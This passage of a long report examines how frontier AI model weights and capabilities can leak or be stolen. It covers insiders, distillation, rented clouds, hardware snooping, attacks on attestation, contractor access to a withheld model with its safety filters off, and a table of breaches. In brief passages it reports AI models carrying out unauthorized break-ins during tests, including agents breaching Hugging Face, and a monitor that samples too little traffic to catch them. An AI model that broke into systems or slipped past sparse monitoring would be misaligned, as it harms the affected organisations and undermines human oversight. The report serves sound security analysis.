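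Ding took information about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, not model weights, so the case supports the view that thieves want other things too. It supports the claim about know-how less well, because he copied thousands of pages of documents from a company laptop rather than carrying ideas out in his head. Better monitoring of uploads might have caught him sooner. An employee who had memorised the main points would have left much less evidence for a jury.

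### How hiring and venture funding spread know-how lawfully

Most researchers who take know-how to a competitor do so legally, by resigning and starting a new job. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Former employees may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they may use their general skills and experience.

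In AI research, that distinction can be very hard to apply. Suppose a researcher spends a year finding that a promising way of training models does not work. At her next company, she never suggests it. Her new employer saves a year of work, although she has copied no files and may not have told anyone a secret.

Venture funding makes such moves easier. A researcher with a good reputation can raise enough money to rent a cluster and test ideas that once required a large company's hardware. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab soon afterwards. Each new company brings knowledge of how a frontier developer works into another organisation, and each needs to hire more people with that knowledge.

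Money can also discourage staff from leaving. AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares that they receive over several years, so an employee of a company whose value is rising gives up a lot by leaving early. This incentive weakens once the company lists on the stock market and employees can sell their shares. Some may then be rich enough to start their own companies. It is hard to measure how much capability spreads through departing staff, since employers rarely disclose which ideas they got from new recruits.

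A government might want to restrict this movement, but the movement also helps the industry. New companies form because experienced people can leave old ones, and researchers improve on methods by discussing them. Restrictions would reduce leaks to foreign competitors but would also slow progress at home.

### How far open models lag behind

People can obtain an open-weight model's abilities without theft or distillation. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Users can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little further.

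The value of stolen weights depends partly on how soon a similar model will be freely available. In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In 2026, it put the gap at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch's 2024 range covers separate tasks and its 2026 figure is a single estimate, so comparing them shows only roughly how much the gap has narrowed.

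Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of how close open models have come to leading closed ones. According to The Insider, it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming, but worse than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights 11 days after introducing the model. For some purposes, stolen Opus 4.8 weights would have been less useful that summer than weights anyone could download for free.

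Running such a model takes a lot of hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they would take 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot itself ran short of compute and temporarily stopped accepting new users. Anyone can download K3's weights, but only people with enough hardware can run the model at full size. Someone who stole the weights of a model this large would need similar hardware to do so.

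These lags are also limited as evidence because they are based on test scores, and developers can prepare a model for well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. They also cover only models that are available to outsiders. If a developer has a much better model that it uses only internally, the true gap is larger than four months.

A short lag between closed and open models also does not prove that capability is leaking. Some developers of open models may catch up mainly through their own research. Others may depend on distillation, and better defences against copying would then lengthen the lag. Amodei believes that distillation is an important reason why Chinese developers are so close. If he is right, closed models supply some of the abilities that later appear in open ones, and treating distillation and open models as two separate leaks would be double counting.

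### What only stolen weights provide

People who prioritise weight security reply that none of these routes provides the model itself. A thief with the weights has an exact copy, including abilities that someone copying the model through its outputs would not have thought to test, and can run it as soon as suitable hardware is available. A competitor that distils the model has to collect its answers and train another model on them, and the result will be worse than the original. A competitor that hires a researcher still has to build and train its own model.

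The thief also gets more than a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. The thief can distil the stolen model without usage limits or the risk of a ban, and can see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a student model than the chosen token alone. The thief can also train the safeguards away, as with an open model.

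This reply is strongest for models that a developer keeps to itself. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. Outsiders cannot buy answers from Model 2 either, and no open model is known to match it. Withholding a model largely stops its capability from leaking through outputs, so guarding its weights matters more.

A stolen copy of a model gives only a temporary advantage because it never improves, while a company that keeps distilling and hiring can follow each new generation of models. A business that wants to sell a cheaper alternative to Claude therefore has little reason to risk a break-in. But a state that wants to find flaws in other countries' computer systems before those countries can fix them might consider even a four-month lead worth the risk.

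## Whether more hardware and more suppliers give intruders more ways in

Developers need machines even for models they don't release to the public, and few own enough, so most rent some. Each rented site adds people who can reach the hardware, and suppliers of data and testing add people who can reach the model. Whether this leads to more losses depends on what these people can actually get at.

### From the training cluster to a rented machine

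During training, a cluster regularly saves a complete copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*, so that a breakdown does not waste weeks of work. The last few checkpoints are nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. Some researchers, storage engineers and automated accounts need permission to read them. Technicians usually don't, but they handle the equipment, which fails often in a large cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A technician replacing a disk could steal the old one and read any unencrypted data on it, or install equipment that an attacker has altered.

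Copies of the weights can also end up outside the cluster. In May 2025, some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry who want to make SL5, RAND's highest security level, achievable for American developers. She expected developers to move the weights back into data centres, and estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and starting to reach SL3.

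The developer next copies the finished weights to storage at each data centre that will run the model. Developers normally encrypt these files, so the main danger comes from people who hold the keys or set the permissions. A mistake in permissions can expose data without any break-in. In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link meant to share some image-recognition models, but it gave access to an entire storage account holding 38 terabytes of data, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security firm Wiz found the mistake in 2023. Wiz sells products that detect such mistakes, but Microsoft confirmed this one and said it had exposed no customers' data.

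The rented machine then holds the decrypted weights in the memory of its AI chips for as long as the service runs. The developer typically controls the software on the machine. Jain and colleagues point out that it does not control the cables and switches around the chips, the other customers on the same network, or who enters the building. They describe several ways to read the weights from those positions:

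- A compromised machine nearby may reach the chips' memory over the management network or through altered drivers.
- Another customer's chip on the same high-speed connection may be able to read its neighbours' memory.
- Someone in the building can attach a recording device to the connection between the machine's main processor and its AI chips.

In an experiment called Hermes, researchers recorded the traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics card and used it to reconstruct a neural network exactly. Such recordings are easy to interpret because ordinary software stores weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in the same order every time. However, Hermes tested only small models on single graphics cards. A frontier model runs on many chips, so a thief would have to record many connections at once.

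Flaws in shared software can give one customer access to another's work without any special equipment. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in an Nvidia program that many cloud providers use to run customers' software on GPUs. With three lines of code, a customer could take over the whole machine and read or alter other customers' models on it. Nvidia released a fix, but each provider had to install it.

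When a lease ends, the developer has to make sure no usable copy remains on the supplier's disks. If it encrypted every copy, it only has to destroy the keys. Copies it has lost track of, such as a file an engineer saved while fixing a fault, are harder to deal with. With short contracts, the developer has to do this more often.

Many more people could therefore get access to a model's weights while it is being deployed to customers than during training. But the evidence for this route consists of experiments and flaws that researchers reported before any known use against a frontier model.

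### Large clouds and specialised clouds

Anthropic's warning about suppliers of uneven maturity seems most likely to apply to neoclouds, which have had less time to build security teams and whose contracts reward building quickly. There is little independent evidence on how their security compares with that of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Large, long-established companies can also have poor security. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations. One was the US State Department, which noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, concluded that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let the attack succeed, and called the company's security culture inadequate. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers had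 got the key.

The research firm SemiAnalysis rates clouds that rent out GPUs, partly by using them. In its first ranking, in March 2025, it put only CoreWeave, a specialised cloud, in the top tier, above Amazon and Google. The ranking suggests that specialised clouds differ a lot from one another and that a developer cannot judge one by its category. It does not show that CoreWeave is harder to break into, because the criteria included speed, reliability and price as well as security.

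Many cloud providers also hold certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor checks whether a company has suitable security controls and follows them. A certificate helps customers rule out careless suppliers, but it is weak evidence that a supplier could withstand an attack by a state, because the auditor does not simulate one.

The two kinds of cloud also expose weights in different ways. Specialised clouds often rent out whole machines, sometimes whole buildings. Tenants then don't share a machine with other customers at the same time, but each gets deeper access to hardware that someone else will use later. In 2019, the security firm Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM, made a harmless change to its *firmware* (the basic software stored in the hardware), and gave the server back. When it rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM said it would reinstall the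 firmware between customers.

Some specialised clouds lease their buildings, so the landlord's guards and technicians also have physical access. But a developer that is a specialised cloud's largest customer has a lot of bargaining power. A company that may pay Nscale $44.6 billion can insist on inspections, and Nscale has a strong reason to agree.

### What protected computing can and cannot do

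Confidential computing could make the choice of host matter less, because it is meant to protect weights even from the company that runs the machine. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the rented machine, and keeps the key.
2. When the machine starts, its processor and AI chips record which software they have loaded and sign a report, using keys that the manufacturers built into them.
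3. The developer's own server checks the signatures and compares the report with the software it expects.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected part of the machine can open.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected part. The hardware stops the host's administrators from reading them and encrypts traffic between the processor and the chips.

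According to Jain and colleagues, current AI chips restrict access to their memory but do not encrypt its contents, because decrypting a model's weights for each use would be too slow. Someone who can probe the hardware directly may still recover the weights. Every part of the system that handles the weights also has to support the protection. If a developer splits a model across several machines and one lacks the protection, the weights on that machine are exposed.

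In October 2025, other researchers described TEE.fail, an attack on the signed reports that uses a device that costs less than $1,000 to build. They placed the device between a server's memory and its circuit board and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their reports. A dishonest host with one of these signing keys could make an unprotected machine look protected, even one with Nvidia chips, and the developer would then send that machine the key that decrypts the model's weights. The manufacturers do not claim to stop such physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a developer worried about its host, because the host has physical access to the servers.

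Confidential computing is still worth having, because an administrator who could once have copied a file now has to tamper with hardware. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth among AI security priorities and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

Jain and colleagues propose a cheaper addition called CloakLM, which scatters the model's weights around the chip's memory so that someone who captures the raw contents cannot easily put the weights back in order. The software running the model keeps a map of their locations and loses almost no speed. Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder, and accept that an attacker who controls the machine's operating system could still read the map.

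Nobody has yet shown how to serve customers at SL5. Thiergart lists as an open question whether developers could keep running inference at that level at all. She argues that every added component gives attackers another way in, so reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems. Renting different chips from many suppliers makes systems more complicated.

### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

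The clearest supplier incidents of 2026 involved companies that provide data and testing. In April, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities, according to The Next Web (2026).

The contractors worked on a platform that Anthropic used to collect data from them. Programs like this usually access a model with an *API key*, which works like a password. The contractors exploited a flaw in the platform to get a key, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. The flaw remained open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks the key also worked for Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on this access.

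Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Thezvi agrees that the contractors probably did not use the model for biological weapons, but worries far more about distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 exchanges or more and measurably improves another model. A simple script could collect 10,000 exchanges in two weeks, at about 700 a day. There is no public evidence that anyone did this.

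Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, though not for hacking (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was (Fortune, 2026). The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

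The two accounts probably describe the same event, because both involve contractors and a vendor's systems, and 7 to 21 April is two weeks. But one describes a flaw that revealed a key, and the other describes a guess about the model's location.

Fortune says the leaked information came from Mercor, a start-up that recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers. Mercor confirmed a breach at the end of March 2026, according to TechCrunch. Mercor traced the breach to LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI models. Attackers had published altered versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. What the attackers took is less certain than the breach itself, because the largest claims came from hackers trying to profit from the data. Bloomberg's report is the only basis for the claim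 that information from Mercor helped anyone find Mythos.

If Bloomberg is right, information from one supplier and a login from another were together enough to reach a model that Anthropic was trying to keep from the public, which shows how small losses can add up. But the people involved could only use the model, not copy it.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic had a longer problem with the same kind of supplier. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic from the about 50,000 people who wrote feedback through outside vendors. Someone had applied a setting meant for internal use, which turned off the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

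Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search what people had written in the 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people Anthropic had asked to test the model's defences. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse, although a few involved material with both harmless and harmful uses.

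Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But it acknowledged that, before April 2026, a person seeking such weapons could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

The number of people who write feedback depends on how much a developer spends on training data, and the number of chips has little direct effect on it. These incidents therefore support a broader claim than the one about hardware, because investment adds suppliers of every kind.

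### One testing firm for several developers

Developers also hire outside firms to test how well their models can hack. The tests often require turning off safeguards, so a tester may have access to a more dangerous version of the model than any customer does. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, that incidents at the three developers involved the same firm, reportedly Irregular.

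Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had carried out break-ins. It reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, or about one in every 47,000 runs. That rate is low, but developers run so many tests that rare failures still happen.

Thezvi criticised Anthropic for noticing the incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic's routine monitoring was unlikely to find them because, according to ai.rud.is, it covers only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which they occurred. If the monitor samples exchanges at random, it has an 82% chance (0.998^100) of completely missing an incident that lasts 100 exchanges.

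In August, US Representative Greg Casar led a demand for information from Anthropic. His follow-up letter lists questions that he says the company failed to answer fully, including whether anyone had warned the company, whether these were the only incidents, and how close one model had come to obtaining money (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

When developers share a testing firm, one mistake can affect several of them at once. One repair can also protect them all, and a specialist firm may know more about safe testing than each developer would alone. Irregular's founders, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, are among Gekker's co-authors. Their paper recommends more outside testing and auditing, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from this.

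### Passwords and keys left in public

Many suppliers and customers of frontier developers are young companies, and some leave passwords and keys where anyone can find them. In November 2025, Wiz published a study of the companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading private AI firms. Wiz searched GitHub for secrets that the companies or their staff had left in code, including in old versions and deleted copies, and found confirmed leaks at 65% of the companies it examined. The companies with leaks were worth a combined total of more than $400 billion. Some of the secrets could have exposed training data or private models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

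Wiz sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. It also did not compare AI companies with others of the same age. GitGuardian, which sells similar software, counted 23.8 million new secrets on public GitHub pages in 2024, 25% more than the year before, so leaks extend well beyond AI companies.

Wiz's results also give little evidence that bigger companies leak more, and careful habits seem to matter more than size. One company with only 14 members on GitHub and no public code had leaked a secret, while another with 60 public projects had leaked none.

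### Stealing computing time

Stolen login details can be worth money even if they lead to no secrets. In May 2024, the security firm Sysdig described thieves who entered a company's cloud account through an old flaw in its web software. They used the login details they found there to run Anthropic's Claude at the company's expense. Their script could test stolen login details against ten AI services. They also used a program that could pass other people's requests through the stolen accounts, which would let them sell access without revealing the login details.

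Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. Later that year it raised the figure to more than $100,000 because newer models cost more to run. Both figures are the most a thief could spend if the account allowed it, not bills that victims received. Still, the increase directly supports the claim that valuable compute makes accounts more attractive to thieves.

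Attackers can also take over whole clusters. In March 2024, Oligo, another security firm, reported that attackers had been breaking into clusters that ran Ray, a widely used program for dividing AI work among machines. Ray did not require a password by default because its makers expected customers to use it only on closed networks, but some had left it open to the internet. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and could also have read models, data and passwords. Oligo valued the machines and computing power that might have been compromised at almost $1 billion, which is far more than anyone is known to have lost.

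### Stolen and smuggled chips

Thieves sometimes steal the hardware. In 2021, during a shortage, someone stole a truckload of graphics cards from the American company EVGA. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, too much for one person to carry away, but a truck could hold ten of them. At roughly $300,000 each, they would be worth about $3 million.

Smuggling involves much larger sums. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

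In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. People in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025.

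The buyers in these cases paid for the chips, and nobody broke into a data centre. Smuggling depends on export rules as much as on investment, since much of it would be ordinary trade without those rules. Smuggling matters for the security of model weights mainly because it supplies the hardware a thief would need to run them.

### Attacks on buildings

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck close to an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. It advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

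The strikes show that a state at war may hit commercial data centres, though these sites served ordinary businesses and Amazon's account gives no reason to think that anyone chose them because of AI. AI companies are putting more hardware within range of such attacks, including a very large AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

Training is more exposed to a physical attack than inference because it needs thousands of chips in one place. Thiergart thinks the incentive for sabotage will grow if AI begins to speed up AI research. A developer that lost a few weeks at that point might never catch up, so a rival state could gain from destroying a cluster even if its own models were just as good. Her argument depends on research speeding up very rapidly, which may not happen. But if it does, better protection of weights would not remove this incentive.

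### Whether spreading the work limits the damage

The usual argument for using several providers is that no single failure can then stop the service, and the Gulf strikes support it. Amazon divides its UAE region into three groups of data centres so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the strikes badly disrupted two of them. Customers who kept a working copy of their service in another country were much better off.

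Theft works differently, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose each of *n* independent sites has a probability *q* of having its weights stolen in a given year and a probability *d* of being out of service at a given moment. The chance of theft from at least one site that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the chance that all sites are out of service at once is *d*^*n*. The table uses invented values of 2% for *q* and 5% for *d*.

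| Sites | Chance that a thief gets the weights | Chance that the whole service is down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | About 0.01% |
| 6 | 11.4% | Less than 0.00001% |

Adding sites makes the service much more reliable but the weights less secure. If one of the six sites is a newcomer with a 10% risk of theft, the overall risk rises to 18.6%. Real sites are also not fully independent, because a flaw in Nvidia's software or a poisoned version of LiteLLM can affect many suppliers in the same week. Spreading the work across sites therefore protects against failures less than the table suggests.

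Using several providers limits the damage from a break-in when a company can divide what it stores among them. If each provider stores only some customers' files, an intruder at one provider cannot take them all. A developer could also divide its models by value, keeping Model 2 and Mythos at a few well-guarded sites and giving newer suppliers only older models. A thief would gain little from those, because open models that anyone can download are nearly as good. The shortage of compute makes this separation harder, because customers want the latest models and much of the new capacity comes from the newer suppliers.

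## What intruders have taken so far

By December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly confirmed that anyone had broken into its systems and taken a model's weights. As far as the public knows, intruders have mostly reached staff messages, login details and source code. In two of the most serious cases, the intruders were researchers who then told the company how they had got in.

The table lists the main break-ins and leaks at AI developers and at Hugging Face since 2023. It leaves out incidents involving suppliers, such as the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview, and staff who copied documents, such as the Google engineer a jury convicted in January 2026. The last column gives a judgement on whether growth contributed. Growth could contribute through *value* (the company had more worth taking), *haste* (people in a hurry skipped a routine check) or *staff numbers* (more people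 had access).

| Date | Company | Intruder | Way in | What the intruder took or could have taken | Did growth plausibly contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | An outsider, apparently without ties to a foreign government | Internal messaging system | Details of OpenAI's technology, including GPT-4 | Perhaps, through value |
| March 2023 | Meta | Unknown | Someone published files meant for approved researchers | Weights of the first LLaMA models | Probably not |
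| January 2024 | Mistral | Employee of a customer | The employee published the customer's copy | Compressed weights of an older model | Perhaps, through haste |
| May 2024 | Hugging Face | Unknown | Its service for running AI applications | Possibly some customers' keys and passwords | Probably, through value |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | No known thief | Database open to the internet without a password | Users' chats and secret keys | Probably, through haste |
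| March to July 2025 | xAI | No known thief | Two keys left on public web pages, months apart | Use of dozens of models, many of them private | Perhaps, through haste |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | None needed | Packaging mistake in a public release | Source code of Claude Code | Perhaps, through haste |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Researchers from Hacktron AI | Public discussion forum | Employees' accounts and internal code | Perhaps, through haste |
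| September 2026 | OpenAI | An employee, prosecutors allege | Recording device in a meeting room | Allegedly, recordings of dozens of meetings | Perhaps, through value and staff numbers |
| By early October 2026 | Anthropic | Researchers from Cathedral Systems | Other companies' business software | Staff messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and some customers' contact details | Perhaps, through value and staff numbers |

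### Outsiders who did not come forward

Only two of the ten rows describe outsiders who broke in without permission and did not report it. In the first, the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, the intruder copied details from employees' discussions but, according to the *New York Times*, did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees at the time, so the size of its staff probably doesn't explain the break-in. OpenAI's value is a more plausible explanation, since ChatGPT had just made the company famous, but nobody has published evidence of the intruder's motive.

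The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which disclosed in May 2024 that someone might have read some customers' keys and passwords. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that attacks had increased significantly in the preceding months, probably because more people were using the company's services and AI was becoming more mainstream. Companies rarely link their own growth to attacks so directly. But Hugging Face gave no figures, and a company that has just been attacked may prefer this explanation to one about its own mistakes.

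In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's incident report, they were trying to solve the test, so the breach is evidence of how exposed systems like Hugging Face's are, but not of theft for profit.

### Leaks without a break-in

In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot was becoming popular around the world, the security firm Wiz checked the company's public systems for weaknesses and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open and control. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted the company, but Wiz could not say whether anyone else had found it first.

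Haste is a reasonable explanation for the open database, because DeepSeek was suddenly serving far more people than before. But Wiz looked because DeepSeek was popular. A less well-known company could have left a similar database open for years without appearing in any list of incidents.

An xAI employee published a key on GitHub that could query at least 60 models, some apparently built for internal work at SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked secrets, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked at the end of April, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. In July, Krebs reported that Marko Elez, then working for the US government's cost-cutting service DOGE, had published another xAI key, which gave access to 52 models. Elez is now one of the founders of Cathedral, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.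 Both keys let people use xAI's models but not copy the weights.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. A new release included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code, roughly half a million lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak had exposed no customer data or passwords. Copies spread on GitHub before the company could have them removed.

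Claude Code's source code shows how Anthropic gets a model to carry out long programming tasks, including which instructions the model receives and how it keeps track of its work. It does not contain Claude's weights. Competitors who make similar tools could learn from the code without hiring anyone from Anthropic or sending Claude a request.

A routine check before release might have caught the mistake, and companies that release software often have more chances to miss one, but there is no published evidence that staff were rushed. Microsoft, a much older company, made a comparable mistake when it exposed 38 terabytes of data, so this kind of leak can happen without rapid growth.

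Some flaws expose data only to someone who already has access to a user's computer. In July 2024, an engineer discovered that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted on users' computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2024), and nobody is known to have used it to steal conversations. Incidents like this one inflate lists of "AI security failures" that don't separate stolen data from data that was only exposed.

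### What Hacktron reached at OpenAI

Three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's systems on 25 July 2026, starting from its public discussion forum. They took over some employees' ChatGPT and coding accounts, which gave them access to internal code. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to a private repository, then stopped. They say they did not study or download any source code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*.

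According to the researchers themselves, OpenAI lost nothing. A hostile intruder with the same access could have copied a lot of code. If OpenAI is right that its main repository does not contain model weights, the intruder could not have copied those.

Hacktron's researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write part of the attack, after Opus 4.8 had failed at it. This fits Anthropic's expectation that attackers will benefit quickly from better models. But the researchers had an authorised version with fewer restrictions on hacking and carried out much of the attack by hand, so an ordinary customer using Opus 5 might have failed.

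The forum ran on another company's software, part of which was out of date. A fast-growing company may neglect a discussion forum while its engineers do more urgent work, but many slow-growing companies also run old software. This forum was dangerous because it was connected to employees' work accounts.

### What Cathedral reached at Anthropic

Cathedral was a few months old when it told Anthropic in early October that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Like Hacktron, it was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Former DOGE employees had founded Cathedral, and it had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the *Washington Post*'s account.

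Cathedral says its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours. They reached transcripts of meetings, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

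The 12-hour figure is weak evidence that the AI agents were decisive, because Cathedral changed both the attacker and the target. Its human researchers had already spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents succeeded against business software from other companies. The comparison therefore cannot show how much faster the agents were, though it suggests that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than its suppliers'.

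The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal practice. Both have commercial reasons for their positions. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the story appeared.

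Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and sided partly with Cathedral. He called them serious and thought they revealed a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software suppliers. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if a company this new could get in, Chinese organisations probably could too.

Anthropic's monitoring also detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic ended the access the same day. The company then disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Such monitoring may stop an intruder from spending weeks inside a network, but it is less useful against someone who needs only an hour to copy the messages in a few channels.

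Heath Mullins, an executive at the security firm ExtraHop, linked the case to AI providers' growth. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, he said that these providers have become prime targets because so many organisations have built their work around them, and that a break-in at one can become a problem for all its customers. This plausibly explains why attackers would choose Anthropic, but it doesn't explain Cathedral's choice, since Anthropic had invited researchers to look for flaws.

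Investment also contributed to this case by funding Cathedral, the company that found the weakness. If a hostile group would otherwise have found it later, Anthropic is better off because Cathedral found it first, even though the publicity was unwelcome.

### The recording device at OpenAI

US prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, hid an audio recorder in a conference room where the company's executives met. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

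The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and he has pleaded not guilty. An indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications but not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors say that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. They say he sorted recordings by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to online storage. They also say he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to The Indian Express. The filing also says that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

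UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that investigators found photographs of a second recording device and of televisions in other OpenAI rooms. Prosecutors think Alfozan may have been preparing to install more devices.

His lawyers deny that he stole trade secrets for Saudi Arabia or has covert ties to its government. They say he has lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship. Before a bail hearing in November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but at the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected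 of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

Even if a court finds that Alfozan made the recordings, it may never be clear whether anyone else heard them. OpenAI says it has no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. But executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and limits on copying files would not have prevented a microphone from recording them. RAND's experts had worried that someone could obtain algorithmic insights this way.

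Prosecutors' account also suggests that OpenAI caught only part of the recording. Staff found the device after it had been in the room for about two days, but the alleged recordings span all of September.

Growth may have contributed by making the conversations in that room more valuable. Rapid hiring is a weaker explanation. Alfozan joined in July 2025, when OpenAI was hiring quickly, but there is no public evidence that it vetted him less carefully than it would have as a smaller company.

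### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reportedly found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. Its finding depends on a careful definition of theft, because weights have certainly leaked.

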